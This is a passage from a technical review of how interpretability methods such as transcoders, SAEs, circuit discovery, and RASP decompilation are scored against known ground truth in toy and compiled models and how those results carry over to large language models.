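Transcoders face a stricter standard than SAEs because they are meant to copy a computation, and different computations can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, builds a small example where the right answer is known.

The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons for each: $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Most inputs are random and sparse, and a transcoder trained on them finds these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same point, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for that point:

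$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original network has no such feature. The transcoder gains from it because it can then represent $p$ with one active feature instead of the three that the correct solution needs. Olah found that the effect depends on how often the point is repeated multiplied by how strongly training rewards sparsity.

To see what goes wrong, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose the other features stay off near $p$.

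| First three inputs | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The outputs match at $p$, but a change to the first input now affects all three outputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output responds to each input, shows this difference. Olah therefore added a penalty on the gap between the two Jacobians, $\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$, which removed the false feature but left the others slightly inaccurate. Olah doesn't expect matching the Jacobians exactly to be the right goal in real models, because superposition probably adds irrelevant detail to the Jacobian.

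Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way. Their features each read from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a handmade two-layer network that computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks the two pairs, and the second combines the results.

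The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any features in the second layer. Its eight working features in the first layer served as a lookup table for the final answer. An ordinary transcoder for each layer found the correct two steps. The difference comes from the sparsity penalty, which increases much less when an already active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature activates there. The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to learn. Larger problems may make this shortcut harder to learn.

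### A known mechanism in GPT-2 small

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried a cross-layer transcoder on a mechanism in a real language model, GPT-2 small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Which years these neurons promote depends on the starting year.

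Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and examined those with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers. Many were relevant, but few behaved like the known neurons:

- The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes numbers above about 60, almost regardless of the starting year.
- One feature affects the answer only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes numbers from about 10 to 30.
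- Another works only for the starting year 11.
- One promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- Others promote even numbers after an odd one, or multiples of 5.

Goodfire notes that the narrow features look like entries in a lookup table. This would fit the toy results, where sparsity favored features for special cases, but Goodfire's experiment can't confirm that sparsity is the cause. Goodfire selected features with a single prompt, while the original analysis had combined many, so some of them may be specific to the year 1711. It also measured each feature's effect in isolation, although features interact in the full model.

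The reference answer is also uncertain. The human-found circuit for this task was one of the two GPT-2 small circuits that failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. A parity feature missing from the original account could be a transcoder error or a part of the model that the earlier researchers overlooked.

### A language model with eight active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* combines natural text with a better reference. Its main model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 largest activations at each token:

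$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

The layer's output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one column of $V_{\text{out}}$ for each active neuron. These are what an SAE or transcoder should find. The researchers trained both on the middle layer, with 8,192 features of which 8 could be active. For each neuron's output vector $v_i$, they took the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction $r_j$ and averaged the results:

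$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, r_j)$$

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder won with other kinds of sparsity as well. These are averages over three seeds:

| Type of sparsity | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder cosine | SAE cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
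| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Better reconstruction doesn't fully explain the difference. The transcoder with 4 active features and the SAE with 16 had almost the same error, but the transcoder's cosine was 0.661 and the SAE's was 0.469.

According to the paper, the transcoder does better because it has to reproduce the layer's response to its inputs, while an SAE only has to rebuild the output, which it can do with directions that don't match the true features. The transcoder also has an advantage in this model because, with 8 active features, it has nearly the same form as the MLP, and copying the MLP's weights would give almost no error. An SAE has to infer from the sum alone which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors went into it, and a linear encoder may be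 unable to do that. The transcoder also did better when its type of sparsity didn't match the model's, which suggests that matching form isn't the only reason. The gap could still be narrower in an ordinary MLP with overlapping features.

The paper gives no chance level for the cosines. A rough calculation for 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions puts it at about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. But a cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from a match. The average also doesn't show whether the transcoder found most neurons approximately or some exactly and others not at all. The share of neurons with a cosine above a strict threshold, such as 0.95, would distinguish these cases.

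### Whether its neurons are the true units

By construction, the neurons correctly describe what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. This does not settle whether they are also the model's features, meaning separate properties of the input.

*Sparse Transformer* supports this with an automated test. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict where else the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to words such as "plan" and "discuss", another to mentions of loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. In 15 of 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for a given next word.

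This evidence is weaker than it looks. The SAEs with partly random components also got 0.87 on automated interpretability, so a high score doesn't prove that the units are the right ones. Some small circuits are also incomplete. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in one prompt, but removing them left 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons carry much of the same information. The objection about squares applies to neurons too. If several neurons share one feature, a transcoder that combined them could be closer to the truth and still get a lower score.

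Results from ordinary language models are mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features each closely match a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these features typically account for about half or more of all feature activations. They also tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained, while other features vary more between runs. These findings make neurons a more plausible reference than researchers had assumed.

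Individual neurons were easy to interpret only at their highest activations and responded to several unrelated things at lower ones. The transcoders also detected common two-word phrases that neurons didn't. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature was active on the phrase in the text that activated it most. This was true of almost none of the selected neurons. Scoring against a reference made only of neurons would treat such features as mistakes.

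*Sparse Transformer* also offers a way to study superposition of known neurons. It trains an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One new neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. Researchers could train SAEs and transcoders on this compressed layer and score them against the sparse neurons. That would be a harder test than the published comparison, because the transcoder could not succeed by copying the layer's weights.

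## Scoring methods that state the algorithm

Someone with a correct list of edges or features must still work out what the model does with them. Some methods try to do this too, and return a program or a written description of the algorithm. Researchers can compare the result with the known program, compare its outputs with the model's, or check whether its intermediate variables respond to interventions as the model's do.

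These tests can disagree. For example, the compiled `frac_prevs` model marks every "x" and then averages the marks in a single attention step, but a method might return a program that counts the "x"s so far and divides by the number of tokens.

| Score | What it checks | Result for the counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the text is the same as the original program | Fails |
| Functional equivalence | Whether the outputs are the same on every input | Passes |
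| Match under intervention | Whether changing a variable has the same effect in the program and the model | Fails |

The input "xacx" shows why it fails the last test. Replacing the count at the end with its value from "xac", which is 1, makes the counting program output 1/4. The model stores only the fraction, not a count, and replacing the fraction with its value from "xac" makes the model output 1/3.

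### Decompiling compiled models

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to read the weights of a compiled model and write its RASP program. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. The decompiler receives each weight matrix as one token, labeled with its shape, position and function. For each line of the program, it writes a RASP function and up to three inputs.

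They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways:

| What the decompiler sees as it writes | Identical program | Valid code | Functionally equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program up to that point | 30% | 60% | 41% |
| Its own output up to that point | 26% | 91% | 73% |

The paper's main figures, more than 30% exact and more than 70% equivalent, come from different rows. Only the second row applies to real use, where nobody has the correct program to supply.

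Exact match can be too strict. In one pair of programs, the first took the absolute value of a count and the second replaced negative values with zero, which makes no difference because counts are never negative. Two different programs may also compile to the same weights, and then the weights don't determine which program the decompiler should write. Functional equivalence can be too lenient, because many random programs do the same thing. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, so the decompiler's training data probably included many of the test functions.

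Compiled weights are much easier to decompile than trained ones. Tracr translates each operation into sparse weights by fixed rules, so an operation leaves a similar pattern in every model, which the decompiler can learn to recognize. Training produces dense weights with no fixed layout. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models as a step toward handling such weights. Size is another obstacle, since their best decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it took as input.

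### Decompiling trained models

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* rewrites the whole of an ordinary trained transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, then removes as much of the program as possible.

The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the first layer, the stream is a token vector plus a position vector, so each attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each part is a readable table, like the attention tables of the sorting models. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths through the network, so the program grows exponentially with depth. The program for one four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter has 16,201,616 lines. The rewriting is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization.

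To shorten the program, the method trains a gate for each connection and penalizes every connection kept. It replaces the other connections with constants and checks that the predictions stay the same. It then tries to replace each remaining table or MLP with a simple library operation, such as "attend to the same token". The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which calculate each letter's share of the input and predict the letter with the largest share.

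The researchers trained small models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted decompilation as successful if the program made all the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of random inputs.

| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Models that didn't | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (11) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (17) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

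(The table counts one model per task, the one that generalized best.)

Some of the programs confirm earlier analyses. The sorting program attends to the smallest number larger than the current one, as researchers had found by hand. The program for copying a string without repeats first records the token before each position. It then finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

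The paper interprets the contrast as evidence that models generalize to longer inputs when they implement short programs. But it measured agreement on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the other models fail. A program for one of those models would also have to reproduce its errors, so decompilation could fail even if the model uses a simple procedure for short inputs. The method can also miss a short program if layer normalization isn't close to linear or an MLP doesn't split into simpler parts. Failed decompilation is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no simple algorithm.

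### Training models to be readable

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the model during training so that it doesn't need decompiling. Each head and MLP reads a few named variables and writes a new one to its own dimensions, as in Tracr. Some heads copy a value from a single token, others count matching tokens, and the MLPs are lookup tables. Training starts with a mixture of options for each choice, such as which variables a head reads, and gradually narrows each mixture to one option. The finished model converts exactly into Python.

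These models exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven RASP tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On the hardest combination of length and vocabulary, they scored more than 50 percentage points lower than ordinary transformers.

An exact program can still be hard to understand. One sorting model was converted into about 300 lines of code with many special rules. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. Even if a decompiler recovered this program perfectly, someone would still have to do most of the work of explaining it.

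The code helps researchers find errors that accuracy scores miss. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined a model of this type that counts how often each number occurs in a list. The model was correct on every list in a sampled test set, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered 6. The code showed that the model had counted to seven correctly but had no "7" among its possible answers, because no training example required that answer.

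A second counting model failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, so a random test could easily miss the problem. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were right on every input. Anyone who reports functional equivalence on a small task should therefore test every input if possible.

The score also depends on how much credit partly correct answers get. On a task that ranks numbers by frequency, 83% of the individual output tokens were right, but only 16% of the complete answers were right.

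### Language-model agents as explainers

A written description is harder to score than a program because it can't be run. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests such descriptions on 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labeled components. An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal with interventions. If the test fails, it can try up to three hypotheses in total.

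The agent then gives each component one of five role labels, such as "indicator" for an MLP that marks every "x". It also describes each component and the whole task in words. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade is used as the score. Their grades agreed substantially with those of human judges.

| Score (maximum 1) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
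|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role-label scores overstate how well the agents did, since an agent that always answered "mapper", the most common label, would score 0.44. The descriptions of components are the best measure of whether an agent understood the mechanism, and even the best agents scored below 0.6 on them. Qwen3-Coder dates from 2025 and the other three models from early 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

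The stronger agents' hypotheses usually followed from their observations, and more errors came from the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed, often because it mishandled tensor shapes or the extra BOS position. Other experiments tested only part of a hypothesis. For the spam-detection model, one agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, then ran an experiment that didn't test this claim. The claim couldn't have been right, because an MLP works on one position at a time.

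An agent can describe a task well without studying the mechanism. The researchers also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 tasks without their prescribed steps. Its task descriptions scored the same as those of the structured agent using the same language model, but it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the tasks. On 4 tasks, it worked out the answer from the examples and never loaded the transformer.

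The researchers also tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, using their own analysis as the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes. An agent might remember the published explanation of a well-known circuit, so the benchmark leaves out indirect object identification.

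### Recovering state machines

Another form of explanation is a state machine, a list of internal states and the probabilities of moving between them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether researchers can recover one from a transformer's activations. The training sequences came from a process with four hidden states. At each step, the current state produces one of six symbols, and the process then moves to a new state with known probabilities. The symbols reveal the state fairly well in the easy setting but reveal little about it in the hard one.

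The method groups activations into four clusters, matches the clusters to the hidden states, and counts how often the model moves between them. These are the average KL divergences from the true transition probabilities, where lower is better:

| Setting | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

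In the easy setting, an untrained model with random weights gave almost the same result as the trained model, probably because even an untrained network gives different symbols different activations. Only the medium setting shows structure that came from training, even though the trained model's results looked best in the easy setting.

Interventions provide information that the clusters can't. X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen state and measured the divergence between the model's prediction and the symbols that state should produce. In the easy setting, the average for the right state lowered the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. In the hard setting, the right and wrong states had almost the same effect.

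The method may have failed in the hard setting because the ground truth describes the process that generated the data, which isn't necessarily the model's algorithm. Even a perfect observer could identify the current hidden state only 38% of the time, so the best predictor tracks how likely each state is. All the models predicted almost as well as possible, so their activations may never have formed four separate states.

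### Several algorithms for one network

Even with perfect tests, more than one algorithm may fit. The small XOR network of Méloux and colleagues had 85 working circuits, with hundreds of interpretations each. This ambiguity arises partly because the interpretation depends on which activations count as "true". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs can output 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, but AND if only 2 does. Later neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but many remain.

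Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network, and no version had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Interchange interventions depend on how researchers map activations to a program's variables, though they seem to offer a stricter test. Researchers apply an invertible mapping $\phi$ to the activation, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to map the result back. Most use a linear mapping, such as a rotation.

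Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

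The counting program for `frac_prevs` is an example of this. Let $\phi$ multiply the stored fraction by the number of tokens so far, which the model can get from the position. For "xac", this gives a count of 1. We put that count into "xacx" and apply $\phi^{-1}$, which divides by 4. The model now outputs 1/4, as the counting program predicts. The explanation that failed before now passes even though the model never counts, because the mapping did the multiplication and division.

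Because each activation identifies the whole input, a more powerful mapping can in effect recover the input, calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and produce an activation that leads to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice. On indirect object identification, nonlinear mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, the most complex mapping was nearly perfect throughout training, but a linear one came close only once the model had learned the task.

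The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable mapping. In a small MLP, accuracy for one of the three algorithms tested stayed near 50% with every type of mapping. A linear mapping avoids the problem, but it can miss variables that the model represents nonlinearly, and there is no agreed rule for how much nonlinearity to allow. Researchers should at least run the same search on a network with random weights and report both scores.

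### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva set aside the question of what the algorithm is and ask only whether two models share it. They make variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behavior on the task. They then check whether each model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If this happens for $n$ rounds and a model is closer to its own variant $s$ times, out of $2n$ comparisons, the score is

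$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

To check the score, they wrote six programs that test whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. They trained 100 transformers to follow each program, using the method behind InterpBench. Pairs of models trained on the same program scored high. Pairs trained on different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

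On indirect object identification, the average was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva relied on those published circuits to make the variants, though, so an incomplete circuit could distort the score. A high score also doesn't explain either model. But if a natural model matched one trained to follow a known program, that program would be a good candidate for the natural model's algorithm.

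### What a compiled model settles

For a compiled model, researchers know which program produced the weights and where each variable is stored. They can therefore reject the counting explanation of `frac_prevs` even when a flexible mapping gives it a perfect score. They can also test a scoring method by giving it the true program, a rewording that keeps the same algorithm, and a false program with the same outputs. A method meant to measure mechanism should accept the first two and reject the third.

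The compiler's record doesn't determine how detailed an explanation should be. "The model averages the marks" and a full list of attention weights can both be correct. If two programs compile to the same weights, no experiment on the model can show which one the programmer wrote.

Flexible mappings probably remain a problem as well. Tracr keeps the token and position in the residual stream at every layer, so different inputs stay distinct, as the theorem requires. Researchers can catch a false match in a compiled model by checking where the compiler put each variable. They have no such record for a natural model, so their conclusion depends on the kind of mapping they allow.

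## Judging whether results hold for large language models

What a result on a small model implies about large language models depends on whether the method succeeded or failed.

### Two inferences

A method's success on compiled models is weak evidence that it will work on large language models. Lindner and colleagues treat tests on compiled models as only a minimum requirement, partly because such models fit more easily into the ways researchers already think about transformers. A method built on the same ideas therefore has an advantage in these tests.

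Failing a small-model test seems to be stronger evidence than passing one. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, reasoning that a method that can't find an accurate circuit in these tiny models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This assumes that small models are easier in every way that matters to the method. To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose that 20 of 100 methods would work on language models, and that half of the other 80 pass a small-model test anyway.

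| | Small models are easier in every relevant way | Something peculiar to small models makes half the good methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good methods that pass | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other methods that pass | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Chance that a method that passed is good | 18/58 = 31% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Chance that a method that failed is good | 2/42 = 5% | 10/50 = 20% |

Before the test, each method had a 20% chance of being good. If small models are easier, passing raises this only to 31%, but failing lowers it to 5%. If small models have a peculiarity that makes half the good methods fail, the test provides no information.

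A method may fail on a small transformer because of a peculiarity of that model, such as having too few features. An SAE looks for a few active features out of many, but a model that only computes `frac_prevs` has just two variables besides its token and position, and it computes both on every input. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs because an SAE could fail on such a model and still work on a language model with many thousands of features. The small gradients of InterpBench models may be another peculiarity, one that affects EAP.

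Researchers can test whether a failure is of this kind by changing the suspected property while keeping the algorithm the same. For example, they could give the model more features by training it on several tasks, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did. If the method still fails, the worst-case argument becomes more convincing.

### Do the same methods win?

Another check is to rank several methods on known circuits and on pretrained language models, and compare the rankings. *MIB* covers four tasks and four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, plus its one semi-synthetic model for indirect object identification. On the semi-synthetic model, it scores methods by AUC over the known edges. The pretrained models have no known edges, so it scores faithfulness there instead:

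$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted input, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If $m$ is 2.5 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and −2 for the ablated model, the faithfulness $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

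These are the results for indirect object identification:

| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
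| Vector similarity, no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Component attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Component attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The rank correlation between the ten methods' performance on the known circuit and on GPT-2 small is about zero. The most extreme case is exact patching, which measures the true effect of replacing each edge. It ranks first on GPT-2 small but does worse than random scores on the known circuit.

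Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. *MIB* evaluates every circuit by inserting corrupted values, which favors methods that used corrupted values in their search. If we compare only those methods and leave out exact patching, the ranking is largely the same for both models. The four edge-level methods do best, followed by component attribution with integrated gradients and then plain component attribution. Exact patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of its failures.

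Rankings also change between pretrained models. Exact patching does far worse on Qwen than on GPT-2 small. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report new entries to the benchmark. One of these, a method that scores whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task. So when rankings differ between a small model and a language model, the small model's artificial construction isn't necessarily the cause. They give no known-circuit score for any of the new methods, so these methods can't be included in the comparison between small models and language models.

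In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four methods on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in pretrained models where people had found circuits. They used the same measure on both types of model. Every method had to return a circuit the same size as the reference circuit. The score was how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, except in the year task, where it was how often the circuit picked a later year.

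| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Subnetwork probing, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten InterpBench tasks, average | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Indirect object | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Later year | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

EAP-IG came first on all ten InterpBench tasks but on only one of the four others. Its losses there were small, so choosing it based on InterpBench would still have worked fairly well. Subnetwork probing, the runner-up on InterpBench, would have been a poor choice for the acronyms task. Its low score may be partly because that task involves selecting whole heads instead of edges.

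Geng and colleagues also tested how reliably faithfulness scores rank circuits. For pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method, they measured how often the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well was ranked higher. With resample ablation, this happened in 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained models and 8.7% in InterpBench. With zero ablation, the rates were 41.2% and 28.9%. A researcher who validated a faithfulness score on InterpBench would therefore underestimate its errors on language models. Some of the difference may come from ties, though, because pairs of equally good circuits can't be misranked but still count toward the total, and many InterpBench circuits score 100%.

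The errors appear to have a similar cause in pretrained models and in InterpBench. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng and colleagues took 50 misranked pairs from each group and tried restoring up to 50 combinations of the original signals for each pair. At least one combination corrected the ranking, including on new prompts, for 49 of the pairs from pretrained models and 47 of those from InterpBench.

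Supervised methods for extracting features outperformed SAEs in language models, as they had in board-game models. In the board-game models, linear probes trained on labels recovered the board far better than SAEs did. In *MIB*, a method that learns directions using a hypothesized algorithm was the best overall at locating variables in language models, while SAE features were no better than the activation's ordinary coordinates. When the variable was the answer to an easy science question in Gemma-2 2B, interventions on learned directions had the predicted effect 88% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for selected coordinates and 70% for selected SAE features.

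### Mechanisms found in both

Small models can also be useful if they share mechanisms with larger models. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence the same way the decompiled program for copying a string does. In Barez and colleagues' example, the sequence A B C A B, an earlier head marks C as preceded by B, and the induction head at the second B finds that mark and copies C.

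Elhage and colleagues identified the induction-head circuit in 2021 in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. In such models, removing induction heads damages in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. The heads appear suddenly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, although Barez and colleagues say the principle is the same. Lindner and colleagues say that even in small attention-only models, later work had to modify the original account to explain in-context learning adequately.

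The Fourier algorithm for modular addition has a counterpart in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add two numbers below 100. The models store each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 37 + 25, the circle with period 10 gives 7 + 5 = 12, which is the same point as 2, so the answer ends in 2. The other circles and the line narrow the answer to 62. Replacing activations with the fitted helix largely preserved the models' answers, so the helix matters to the computation. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't determine exactly how the models combine two helices into the helix of the sum.

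The small model and the language models both use waves to add, but the details differ. The small model's frequencies, such as 14 and 35, depend on the random seed, whereas the language models' periods suit decimal numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) report a further difference in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. A pretrained GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition used slow waves for the rough size of the answer and fast waves for properties such as whether it is even. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch used only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving it pretrained token embeddings restored its performance. A small model trained only on addition could therefore lack part of the mechanism because it never learned from text.

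Counting also takes a different form in a large model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line. The small histogram models could store a count as a distance along one direction, but Claude stores it as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare it with a similar one for the line width, which shows how much room is left. The researchers changed the predicted line breaks by intervening on the count, and they found character sequences that disrupt it.

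Copy-suppression, which also appeared in the sorting models, was first found in a language model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small that lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict that word and it has already appeared in the text. This account explained 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary text. Urdshals and Urdshals studied which training data lead to such a head in sorting models, but doing the same with language models would take a lot of compute.

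### Arithmetic without a familiar algorithm

Other attempts to find an expected algorithm in language models have failed. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) found that a small transformer trained on five-digit addition computes carries between digits. *MIB* looked for a carry in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Suppose the model is adding 17 + 25, which carries a one. Replacing that carry with the carry of zero from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. With the best method and layer, such interventions had the predicted effect 44% of the time in Gemma-2, which the researchers consider chance level, and 65% of the time in Llama-3.1.

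The models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form these methods can't find. Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as a single token, so digit-by-digit addition is less necessary. A model that adds by representing numbers as points on circles doesn't need a carry.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached the more general conclusion that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers. Lin and colleagues used the same phrase for Othello-GPT. Many individual neurons in the models respond to simple patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180, and raise the logits of the matching numbers. Together, these neurons account for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic, though no single neuron determines the answer.

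This may be compatible with the helix. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 can seem to implement a rule for answers that end in a certain digit, and one that follows a slower wave can seem to implement a rule for answers in a certain range. Both descriptions may fit the same neurons, as in the dispute over permutations. As with the move detectors in Othello-GPT, a long list of rules could be correct even where a small model has a short formula.

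### Language models with readable parts

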